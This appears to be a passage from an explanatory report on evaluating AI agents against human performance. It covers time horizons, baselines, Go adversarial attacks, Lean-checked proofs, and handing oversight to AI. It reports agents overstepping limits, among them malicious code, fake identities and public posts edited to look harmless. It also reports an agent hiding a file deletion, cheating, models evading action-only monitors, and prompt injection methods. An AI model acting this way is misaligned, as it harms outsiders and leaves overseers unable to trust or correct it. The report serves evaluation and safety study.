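The table shows how quickly the horizon has grown. The figure for GPT-4 comes from *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), and the figures for the two Claude models come from Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The latest figure comes from METR's November update, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

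| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | 110 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a working week |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to Faisal, it now doubles every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold each year. The recent figures are rough. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is wide because the tests contained few very long tasks and METR had often guessed how long people would need for those. For the November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

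METR uses human time only as a measure of task difficulty. It records how long a professional needs to complete a task successfully, not how often professionals fail. An agent with a one-week horizon fails half of the tasks that take a professional a week. Its horizon therefore does not establish parity with a person who works for a week.

For most jobs, an employer would want far better odds. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and succeeds 80% of the time on eight-hour tasks. According to the curve, it would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes, and 99.9% of the time only on those that take less than a minute. The curve may not hold at such extremes, but the example shows that the 50% horizon is a poor guide to reliability.

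The horizon also depends on the kind of task. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that software could score all of METR's original tasks automatically, and AI learns best from tasks of that kind. The November update included some tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

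Companies' internal results support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with the horizons OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the reported ones.

None of these figures measures harm. METR counts one failure whether an agent gives up on a task or deletes a customer database while attempting it.

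### Weak human baselines

Many published comparisons between AI and people have a more basic weakness in their human baselines, the human scores that researchers compare with those of AI models. The position paper *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 baselines and concluded that the usual methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support claims that a model is "super-human". It recommends standards for designing, running and reporting baselines, and provides a checklist.

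*HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmark reports for models that interpret images and found that 49 included a human baseline. Only one of the 49 stated how much time people had, and only one gave the resolution of the screen they looked at.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers for much of the missing information. It asks them to report how many people took part in the human baseline, how they were recruited, what qualifications they had and what resources they could use. Those without a human baseline are asked to explain why.

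These details can decide whether an AI passes. Suppose ten people average 70% on a test, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The 95% confidence interval for the human average runs from about 59% to 81%, so a model that scores 78% may be no better than people. Hiring experts or giving everyone another hour could also raise the human average above 78%. And a programmer researchers hire for an afternoon doesn't know the code as well as the employee the agent would replace.

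### When an agent breaks the rules

An agent can also do something that nobody asked for and that no decent employee would consider. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing seven models on a cybersecurity challenge in which each agent had to find protected data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

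In the worst case, the agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, and faulty instructions made the challenge look impossible in some runs. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Its follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), argues that the episode matters beyond testing because people increasingly leave models to do long tasks unsupervised.

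One possible excuse is that the agent thought everyone it dealt with was part of the simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulations and found that the model often did reason this way, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models.

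Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. The incident is hard to turn into a rate because the nine runs are not independent cases. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

Lesser forms of cheating are easier to measure. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often 20 models cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates ranging from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

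A gap that wide can't be due to chance, but the order of the best models could be. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times. With one variant per scenario, a model would have 125 runs, so 0.8% would be a single run. Some scenarios evidently had more variants, but the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, at 1.1%, may still be very few runs.

### Is there a human rate to compare with?

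Gray Swan's results include no comparable human figure, but researchers could produce one by putting office workers through the same scenarios and counting how many tamper with the scoring or delete a colleague's file. By the rule of three, 300 runs without cheating would show a human rate below 1%. People might behave better because they knew they were being watched, but the same may be true of AI models. The experiment would be worthwhile because people take shortcuts too, and nobody knows whether a rate of 4% is better or worse than theirs.

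It is hard to measure how often people create fake identities to get malicious code accepted, because employers hear only about the misconduct they discover and don't record how many assignments their staff completed honestly. The true rate among professional security testers is surely very low. If it were one in 100,000 assignments, showing that an agent was no worse would take about 300,000 runs without an incident, and the agent's evaluators would first have to establish the human rate.

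An absolute target makes more sense here. A buyer could treat any deliberate attack by the agent on an outsider during testing as a failure, regardless of how people behave, much as aviation authorities do not allow any single fault to cause a catastrophe. Like aviation's failure targets, this rule might reject an agent that is safer than people, but the buyer would have no way of knowing that the agent was safer.

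Where human rates do exist, they partly reflect the consequences people face for misconduct. A lawyer who forges a document can lose their licence, a programmer who sabotages a project will struggle to find another job, and both can be sued or sent to prison. An agent has no licence or reputation of its own and cannot pay damages. The company that built it or uses it may be liable, but liability deters misconduct only if people there can see what the agent is doing and stop it.

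Companies therefore have to restrain agents by other means, such as narrow permissions, spending limits and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. But they can record everything an agent does, which few employees would put up with.

### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

An agent that reads emails and web pages can mistake text in them for instructions. An attacker might hide a line in an invoice telling the agent to send payment to a different account. This is called prompt injection. In AISI's test, an agent planted such instructions for other AI systems to find.

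People fall for fraudulent emails too, so a human comparison seems possible. In spring 2025, AISI hosted a contest in which participants tried to make AI agents break their rules, using prompt injection and other methods. One attack described by the news site The Decoder got an agent to reveal another patient's medical record. Gray Swan (2025), which organised the contest, counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, a rate of 3.4%. If an office's staff fell for 5% of fraudulent emails, the agents might appear to have passed a parity test.

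But attackers can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^n$. At 3.4%, an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts and a 97% chance in 100. Agents have become harder to fool since then. In Gray Swan's contest of November 2026, 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model succeeded, but even at that rate an attacker would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

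An employee who received 1,000 suspicious messages would become wary long before the last one and warn colleagues. An agent that starts each conversation afresh may not notice the pattern. An attacker can also practise on their own copy of the model and then send only a message that works, which will probably work on many other copies. The average success rate therefore matters less than the effort needed to find one reliable attack.

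### Fewer errors per task, more harm in total

An agent that makes fewer mistakes than people at every task may still do more harm because it performs many more tasks. For example, an agent that makes half as many errors per task as a worker but performs 100 times as many tasks makes 50 times as many errors in total.

| | Worker | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per year | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Errors per task | 2% | 1% |
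| Errors per year | 20 | 1,000 |

Total harm is the number of tasks times the errors per task times the average harm per error. If each error does the same harm, the agent does 100 × 0.5 = 50 times as much harm as the worker. To do no more harm than the worker, it would need an error rate of 0.02%, a hundredth of the worker's.

Whether this is a reason to reject the agent depends on who, if anyone, would otherwise do the work. If the agent replaces 100 workers, they would have made 2,000 errors, so the agent halves the harm. If it replaces one worker and the other 99,000 tasks are new, it adds 980 errors, which the company should weigh against the value of the extra work. The extra work may be worth those errors if the agent answers customers who used to get no reply, but not if it sends out unwanted loan offers. A test of errors per task gives the same result in all these cases.

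The harm per error can also change. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that cheating could do more harm even if its rate stays constant, because more capable models may find more damaging and harder-to-detect methods.

Speed also leaves less time to notice a fault before it affects many tasks. Suppose a bad update makes the agent get every task wrong, and nobody realises for two days. At 100,000 tasks a year, it would get almost 550 wrong. A worker who misunderstood a new rule for two days would get about eight wrong.

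The copies can also influence one another, so a rate measured on agents working alone may be too low. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, some of which could see their teammates' work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

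Having people check everything would catch many errors but use up much of the benefit. In GDPval, professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's version. At that rate, an agent that does the work of 100 people would need 27 people to check its output. Some of its work may also be too difficult for people to check.

### Code review and insurance claims

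A human-parity criterion works much better when the agent has one narrow job with good records. In code review, an engineer reads each proposed change to a program and looks for mistakes before the company adopts it. Each change is a natural unit of comparison, and the agent and the engineer can review the same one. The company can also plant bugs, so that it knows some of the mistakes each reviewer should find.

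If engineers miss 20% of serious bugs and the margin is 5 percentage points, the formula used for chest X-rays gives about 1,000 planted bugs in each arm. A large software company could run that test in a few weeks. The bugs should be new, because the model may have learned famous old ones from its training data.

Insurers likewise record every claim and decision, and can put a price on many of their errors. But they tend to learn of a wrongful refusal only if the customer appeals. Suppose staff wrongly refuse 2% of claims and one in ten of those customers appeals successfully. The AI wrongly refuses 4%, but its letters are so convincing that only one in 20 does. The insurer would record successful appeals on 0.2% of claims in both cases, although the AI makes twice as many wrongful refusals. To detect the difference, senior staff could re-examine a random sample of decisions without knowing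 who made them.

Parity on ordinary cases would still not be enough if people are trying to deceive the agent. Past claims contain tricks that fraudsters used on people, but not phrases that would make a language model approve a payment. In the AISI incident, a human reviewer stopped the malicious code. A project that relied on AI for review would need to know how the AI handles code written to fool it. The test should therefore include such attacks and set a separate limit for them.

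The agent's access must also be limited to what the job requires. An agent that reviews code but holds the passwords to the company's servers could do most of what a general-purpose agent could, and a test of its reviewing would not cover any of that. If it can only post comments and an engineer has to approve each change, the most likely serious failure is a missed bug, which the test measures. An insurer could similarly let an agent approve small claims but have it send large claims, and any claim it would refuse, to a person.

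Claims handling has another advantage, because the number of claims depends mainly on how many accidents customers have, not on how fast the agent works. An agent that halves the error rate therefore nearly halves the number of errors. This is less true of code review if AI also writes the code, since faster agents can then produce more changes to review.

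## Go programs and machine-written proofs: judging AI that outperforms people

Some AI systems do their task far better than any person and easily pass a human-parity criterion, but that doesn't always make them safe to rely on. The best programs for the board game Go are much stronger than human champions, yet people who know a certain trick can beat them almost every time. In mathematics, AI has proved results that people had failed to prove for decades. Mathematicians can accept those results without knowing how often the AI makes mistakes, because another program checks every step of the proof.

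### How to beat a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, each trying to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, uses a neural network that learned by playing against itself, and searches through possible continuations before each move.

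Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo set to play much better than the best humans. More searching helped KataGo only a little. At ten million search steps per move, which would take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games.

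The attacking program loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into surrounding a small group of the attacker's stones. KataGo's stones join up into a ring, which the attacker surrounds from outside. KataGo does not rescue the ring as the empty points next to it fill up. Its estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the attacker captures the ring. A person can easily see the danger and explain it to a beginner.

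People can also learn the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The researcher won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Others have since used the method against several other top programs.

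Go players had used KataGo since 2019 and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. KataGo's ordinary results would hardly have revealed it. Suppose KataGo wins 99.9% of games against people who don't know about the weakness and 10% against people who do. If one opponent in 1,000 knows about it, KataGo still wins 99.8% of its games, but if everyone learns about it, KataGo wins only 10%. Average accuracy can also hide an AI's failures on rare diseases in chest X-rays, but publishing those failures doesn't make the diseases more common.

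The comparison with people is slightly unfair to KataGo, because the researchers could play a frozen copy of it as often as they liked and query its neural network directly. A human professional might also have habits that a patient opponent could exploit, but nobody can study a person that way. Still, a professional who lost twice to the same trick would start looking out for it, while KataGo will keep losing to it until its developers retrain it.

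### Defences against the attack

KataGo's developers began adding positions from the attack to its training in December 2022. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against a retrained version. After further training, the attacker found a slightly different way to build the ring and won 47% of 400 games.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training new attackers against each. The table gives the results when the defending program used 65,536 search steps per move.

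| Defence | Games the new attacker won |
|---|---|
| More training on examples of the attack (KataGo in May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds in which an attacker and the defender took turns training against each other | 42% |
| A different type of neural network, called a vision transformer | 78% |

The first two defences seem to have helped, since the original KataGo lost 82% of games even with a million steps per move. But training the attacker that won 42% took only about a quarter of the computing power used to train its opponent. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one known attack took few resources, but they could always train another attack that worked. Most of the reliable attacks still used a ring. The vision transformer had the same weakness, so they suspect the cause is training by self-play, in which a program may rarely meet opponents that play differently from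 itself.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but there are also reasons to expect them to be less vulnerable than other AI systems. KataGo is far better than people at its task, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the program trains entirely against an opponent playing to beat it. An AI that approves insurance claims has none of these advantages.

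Tseng and colleagues wanted a program that would not lose through mistakes a person would avoid, and that nobody could learn to beat without substantial resources. The first requirement applies a form of human parity to the worst mistakes instead of average performance. An insurer could adopt both requirements by giving a team a fixed budget to deceive its claims AI, then trying the successful tricks on experienced staff. If the staff recognize most of the tricks, the AI is not ready to work alone, however well it performs on average.

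### Proofs that a computer can check

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smoothly moving fluid in three dimensions could reach infinite speed in a finite time under these equations. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. The fluid starts at rest, a smooth outside force acts on it, and its energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents working together found the proof in 88 hours.

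The company's GPT-6 Astra model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and checking it. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules from the axioms or results already proved. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that this check gives mathematicians confidence in the result. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that anyone can repeat the check, so nobody has to rely on OpenAI's claim that the proof passed.

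This check doesn't depend on whether the AI matches mathematicians. Suppose only one in 1,000 of an AI's attempted proofs is correct, a far worse record than any professional's. Lean rejects the other 999, and the one it accepts is as trustworthy as if the AI never made mistakes. A higher error rate only wastes more of the company's computing time. Comparing the AI with people would have been little use here anyway, since people had never solved this problem.

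But a checked theorem does not guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. For *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026), Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which equals −1 when *x* is 0, although the original expression equals 1. The model used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might have concluded that the faulty version was sound.

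Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. One estimate in the paper requires bounds on four more derivatives (rates of change) of a function than it controls. The closest Lean version requires five more, and its weaker conclusion is proved differently. They do not claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that Lean establishes the theorem, but they want mathematicians to review the written proof like any other. That review matters to anyone who wants to reuse an intermediate result from the paper, because Lean may have checked a different one.

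### Why most work has no proof checker

Verification can replace a parity test when people can state exactly what they want and easily check whether they have it. Mathematicians had already written down the Navier–Stokes problem precisely, and OpenAI proved two of the official statements. For most software, writing the right statement is the hard part. A reader commenting on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), a blog post, notes that a formal check shows whether programmers built what they wrote down, not whether they wrote down the right thing. A proof can be hard to find as long as it is easy to check. Finding the Navier–Stokes proof took about 130 billion tokens (pieces of text) of AI output.

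Go's exact rules let a simple program check whether a move is legal and who has won, but they aren't enough for it to check whether a move is the best one, because that depends on more continuations than any computer can examine.

Checking an AI's diagnosis is often slow, expensive or harmful, and it catches false alarms much better than missed disease. A biopsy can show whether a cancer the AI flagged is real, but no screening programme could biopsy everyone the AI clears, so missed cancers may come to light only months later.

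Tasks given to general-purpose agents usually lack such a precise statement. "Deal with this customer's complaint" has no formal definition, and if a company substitutes something measurable, such as a closed ticket, an agent can close the ticket without helping the customer. Software can still check parts of the work, such as whether a set of accounts balances or a prescription stays below the maximum dose. Companies should run these checks on every case, because that is safer than relying on a low average error rate. They still need another test for the rest of the job, since accounts can balance even if every payment went to the wrong person.

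Most AI that outperforms people will therefore do at least some work that nobody can fully verify. A human-parity criterion, the obvious fallback, has several problems when the AI is better than the people it is compared with.

### Human answers as the answer key

Doctors' diagnoses make a poor answer key for any AI, and the problem grows as the AI improves. Suppose senior doctors label 1,000 scans as healthy or diseased and get 100 of them wrong. The table compares three AIs.

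| | Correct where doctors are right (900 scans) | Correct where doctors are wrong (100 scans) | True accuracy | Score against doctors' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that copies the doctors | 900 | 0 | 90% | 100% |
| Better AI | 880 | 80 | 96% | 90% |
| Perfect AI | 900 | 100 | 100% | 90% |

The better AI agrees with the doctors on the 880 scans that both get right and the 20 that both get wrong, so it scores 90%. A perfect AI scores the same, and the AI that copies every human mistake scores highest. Once an AI is better than the people who write the answer key, its score no longer measures how good it is, and training it to score higher may make it worse.

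This is a fault in the answer key, and evaluators can often fix it and still compare the AI with people. They can use more accurate tests or follow-up, as researchers did for chest X-rays and breast screening. It is cheaper to re-examine only the scans on which the AI and the doctors disagree. In the example, the better AI and the doctors disagree on 100 scans. The AI is right on 80 and the doctors on 20, so the AI makes 60 fewer mistakes overall. Both are wrong on another 20 scans, which do not affect this difference, but evaluators would need to find them to know how accurate the AI is.

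Review by an expert panel works only if the experts can recognise the right answer on a second look. If the AI detects signs that no expert can see, the panel will keep overruling it. Waiting for outcomes is then the only fair test, and it may take years.

### When a safer system already exists

Suppose human drivers cause 100 serious injuries over a certain distance, an existing self-driving system causes 20, and a new one would cause 80. The new system passes a human-parity test because it would prevent 20 injuries if it replaced human drivers, but replacing the existing system with it would add 60. Human parity is therefore too low a standard once a much safer system is available.

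An alternative is to compare each new system with the best existing one. This works well if buyers can choose either but, as in colonoscopy, it could leave those who can't afford the best system with no AI at all. A slightly worse system with different flaws might also be worth having, so that a single fault does not affect everyone, although Go programs from several developers shared a weakness to the ring attack.

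*The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) proposes a legal version of the rising standard. When a person causes an accident, American courts usually ask whether they were negligent, or less careful than a reasonable person would have been. When a machine causes the same accident, its supplier is generally liable even without negligence. Abbott argues that this discourages companies from replacing people with safer machines. He proposes that if a supplier can show that its machine is safer than a reasonable person, courts should judge the machine's action by the negligence standard too. *Reasonable Robots* (Abbott, 2020) makes the same case.

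Once machines are safer and practical to use, Abbott would have courts judge people against machines. Suppose a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead of someone driving at 40 miles per hour, and the driver hits the child. If the same model of car under automated control would have stopped in 100 feet, the driver is liable, even if no human driver could have stopped in time. People could still drive, but at their own financial risk. The new standard would not apply if:

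- no such machine existed at the time;
- the defendant could not get one;
- it was prohibitively expensive;
- there was another overriding reason not to use it, such as a law requiring a human operator.

Eventually, courts would judge machines against other machines as well.

The proposal compares what the person did with what the machine would have done in the same situation, not their average records. In Abbott's example, a self-driving car is ten times safer than people in general but half as safe on ice. A careful driver who skids on black ice would not be liable if the car would have crashed too. The same approach would deal sensibly with failures like KataGo's, because a supplier could be liable for a machine's mistake that any competent person would have avoided, however good the machine's average is.

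Abbott concedes that people injured by a machine would find it harder to win compensation, but expects most of them to prefer the lower risk of injury. The lower risk is little comfort to someone who has been hurt. A court also has to work out what the machine would have done. This is fairly easy for braking distances, or for a scan that a hospital can run through the software again, but much harder for an agent that spent a morning negotiating with suppliers, because the suppliers might have replied differently to a different agent.

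Since liability applies only after an injury, it also can't replace approval beforehand where one failure could be catastrophic.

### Tasks that people do not do

Evaluators cannot measure human error rates on tasks that people have never done. OpenAI's 10,000 agents exchanged 2.7 million messages in less than four days while working on a problem, and no human team has ever worked that way. No one supervises thousands of agents in real time without AI, either.

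This rules out a direct parity test, but evaluators often don't need to judge how the AI works. If an AI designs a new drug by a method no chemist could follow, regulators can test the drug in the same trials as any other. They need to know whether the drug works and what its side effects are, and they couldn't learn either from a human error rate in drug design.

The problem is more serious when the AI acts directly, with no product to test first. Suppose an AI balances an electricity grid by making thousands of adjustments a second. People cannot do that job, but they used to run the grid in a slower way, so the operator can compare blackouts under the two arrangements. If the service is new, the alternative is to do without it. Society then has to decide how much harm the service may cause, and it can express that decision more directly with an absolute target like aviation's than with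 a comparison with people.

### When a failure can do more harm

A more capable AI can do more damage each time it fails, even if it handles no more tasks. Suppose one employee in 10,000 each year deliberately does as much damage as they can, up to $1 million. The expected loss is $100 per employee per year. An AI with the same chance of turning on its employer, but enough skill and access to cause $10 billion of damage, has an expected loss of $1 million a year. To be no worse than the employee, the AI could have at most a one in 100 million chance of turning on its employer each year.

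Limited capabilities may be the main reason current models have not done more harm. In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training would prevent it. METR considered Anthropic's evidence far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. If limited capability is what keeps the risk low, a more capable model could be as reliable as the last one and still be more dangerous.

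Greater capability can also make failures harder to notice. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which is one of the main things people monitor. The models have also become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. When testers told models to escape from weakly secured simulated environments, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute found that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

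A more capable model may also make fewer accidental mistakes, so not every improvement in AI is dangerous. Restricting the AI's access helps too. In the example, an AI that can reach only $1 million worth of systems is no worse than the employee. But for an AI with wide access, the acceptable failure rate has to fall as the possible damage grows, as it does in aviation, and requiring the AI to be as reliable as a person keeps that rate fixed.

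### Handing oversight to AI

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, defends a form of parity even for very capable AI. He argues that an AI company should hand its research, including the work of making later models safe, to AI agents without meaningful human oversight when doing so would be safer than keeping people in charge. Human overseers also make mistakes, leak secrets and overlook problems, so keeping them is not automatically safer.

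Human oversight may also be nominal. Clymer imagines agents that complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day, as much work as 5,000 people do in an eight-hour day. A researcher who approves all of it is not really checking the work.

Clymer sets two conditions. The agents must be more capable than the people they replace in every respect that matters to the work, even when testers try hard to make them fail. They must also be more trustworthy, which means they are about as safe as they appear in tests and will remain at least as safe as people until the work is finished. Clymer expects the first condition to be fairly easy to test. A company could, for example, train a model without any research from 2024 and see whether it rediscovers that year's results.

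Clymer offers four ways to argue for trust, which a company could combine:

- The agents are not hiding bad intentions, and will keep checking one another so that they stay safe.
- Automatic monitoring prevents them from doing serious harm even if they are misaligned.
- AI agents have already researched the decision under close human supervision, and more human research would be unlikely to change the conclusion.
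- The agents have incentives to behave well, such as rewards for reporting one another's misconduct.

The first argument also requires that the agents do not all go wrong together. If they are near-identical copies, one bad idea could spread through all of them, whereas human overseers might have noticed it. Clymer suggests that if the agents start out safe and the work gets harder gradually, they could correct small problems as they arise and so stay safe, but does not know whether this would happen in practice.

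This is a much better parity test than a comparison of average scores, because it covers intentions, shared failures and agents' behaviour over time. It is also very hard to pass. KataGo looked superhuman in ordinary play for years, and its retrained versions beat the old attack but lost to new ones. Good behaviour in past tests is therefore limited evidence of how agents will behave in untested situations. METR's review and the UK institute's report both suggest that, in late 2026, developers could not reliably show that their most capable models had no hidden bad intentions. On that evidence, no company could yet show that it had met Clymer's second condition.

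Clymer also compares only two options, AI oversight and human oversight, and does not address how much risk is acceptable overall. If people can't keep up with the agents and nobody can show that the agents are trustworthy, both options may be too dangerous. The company could instead slow the work to a pace that people can check, much as a plane can divert to a clear airport when it can't land safely in fog.
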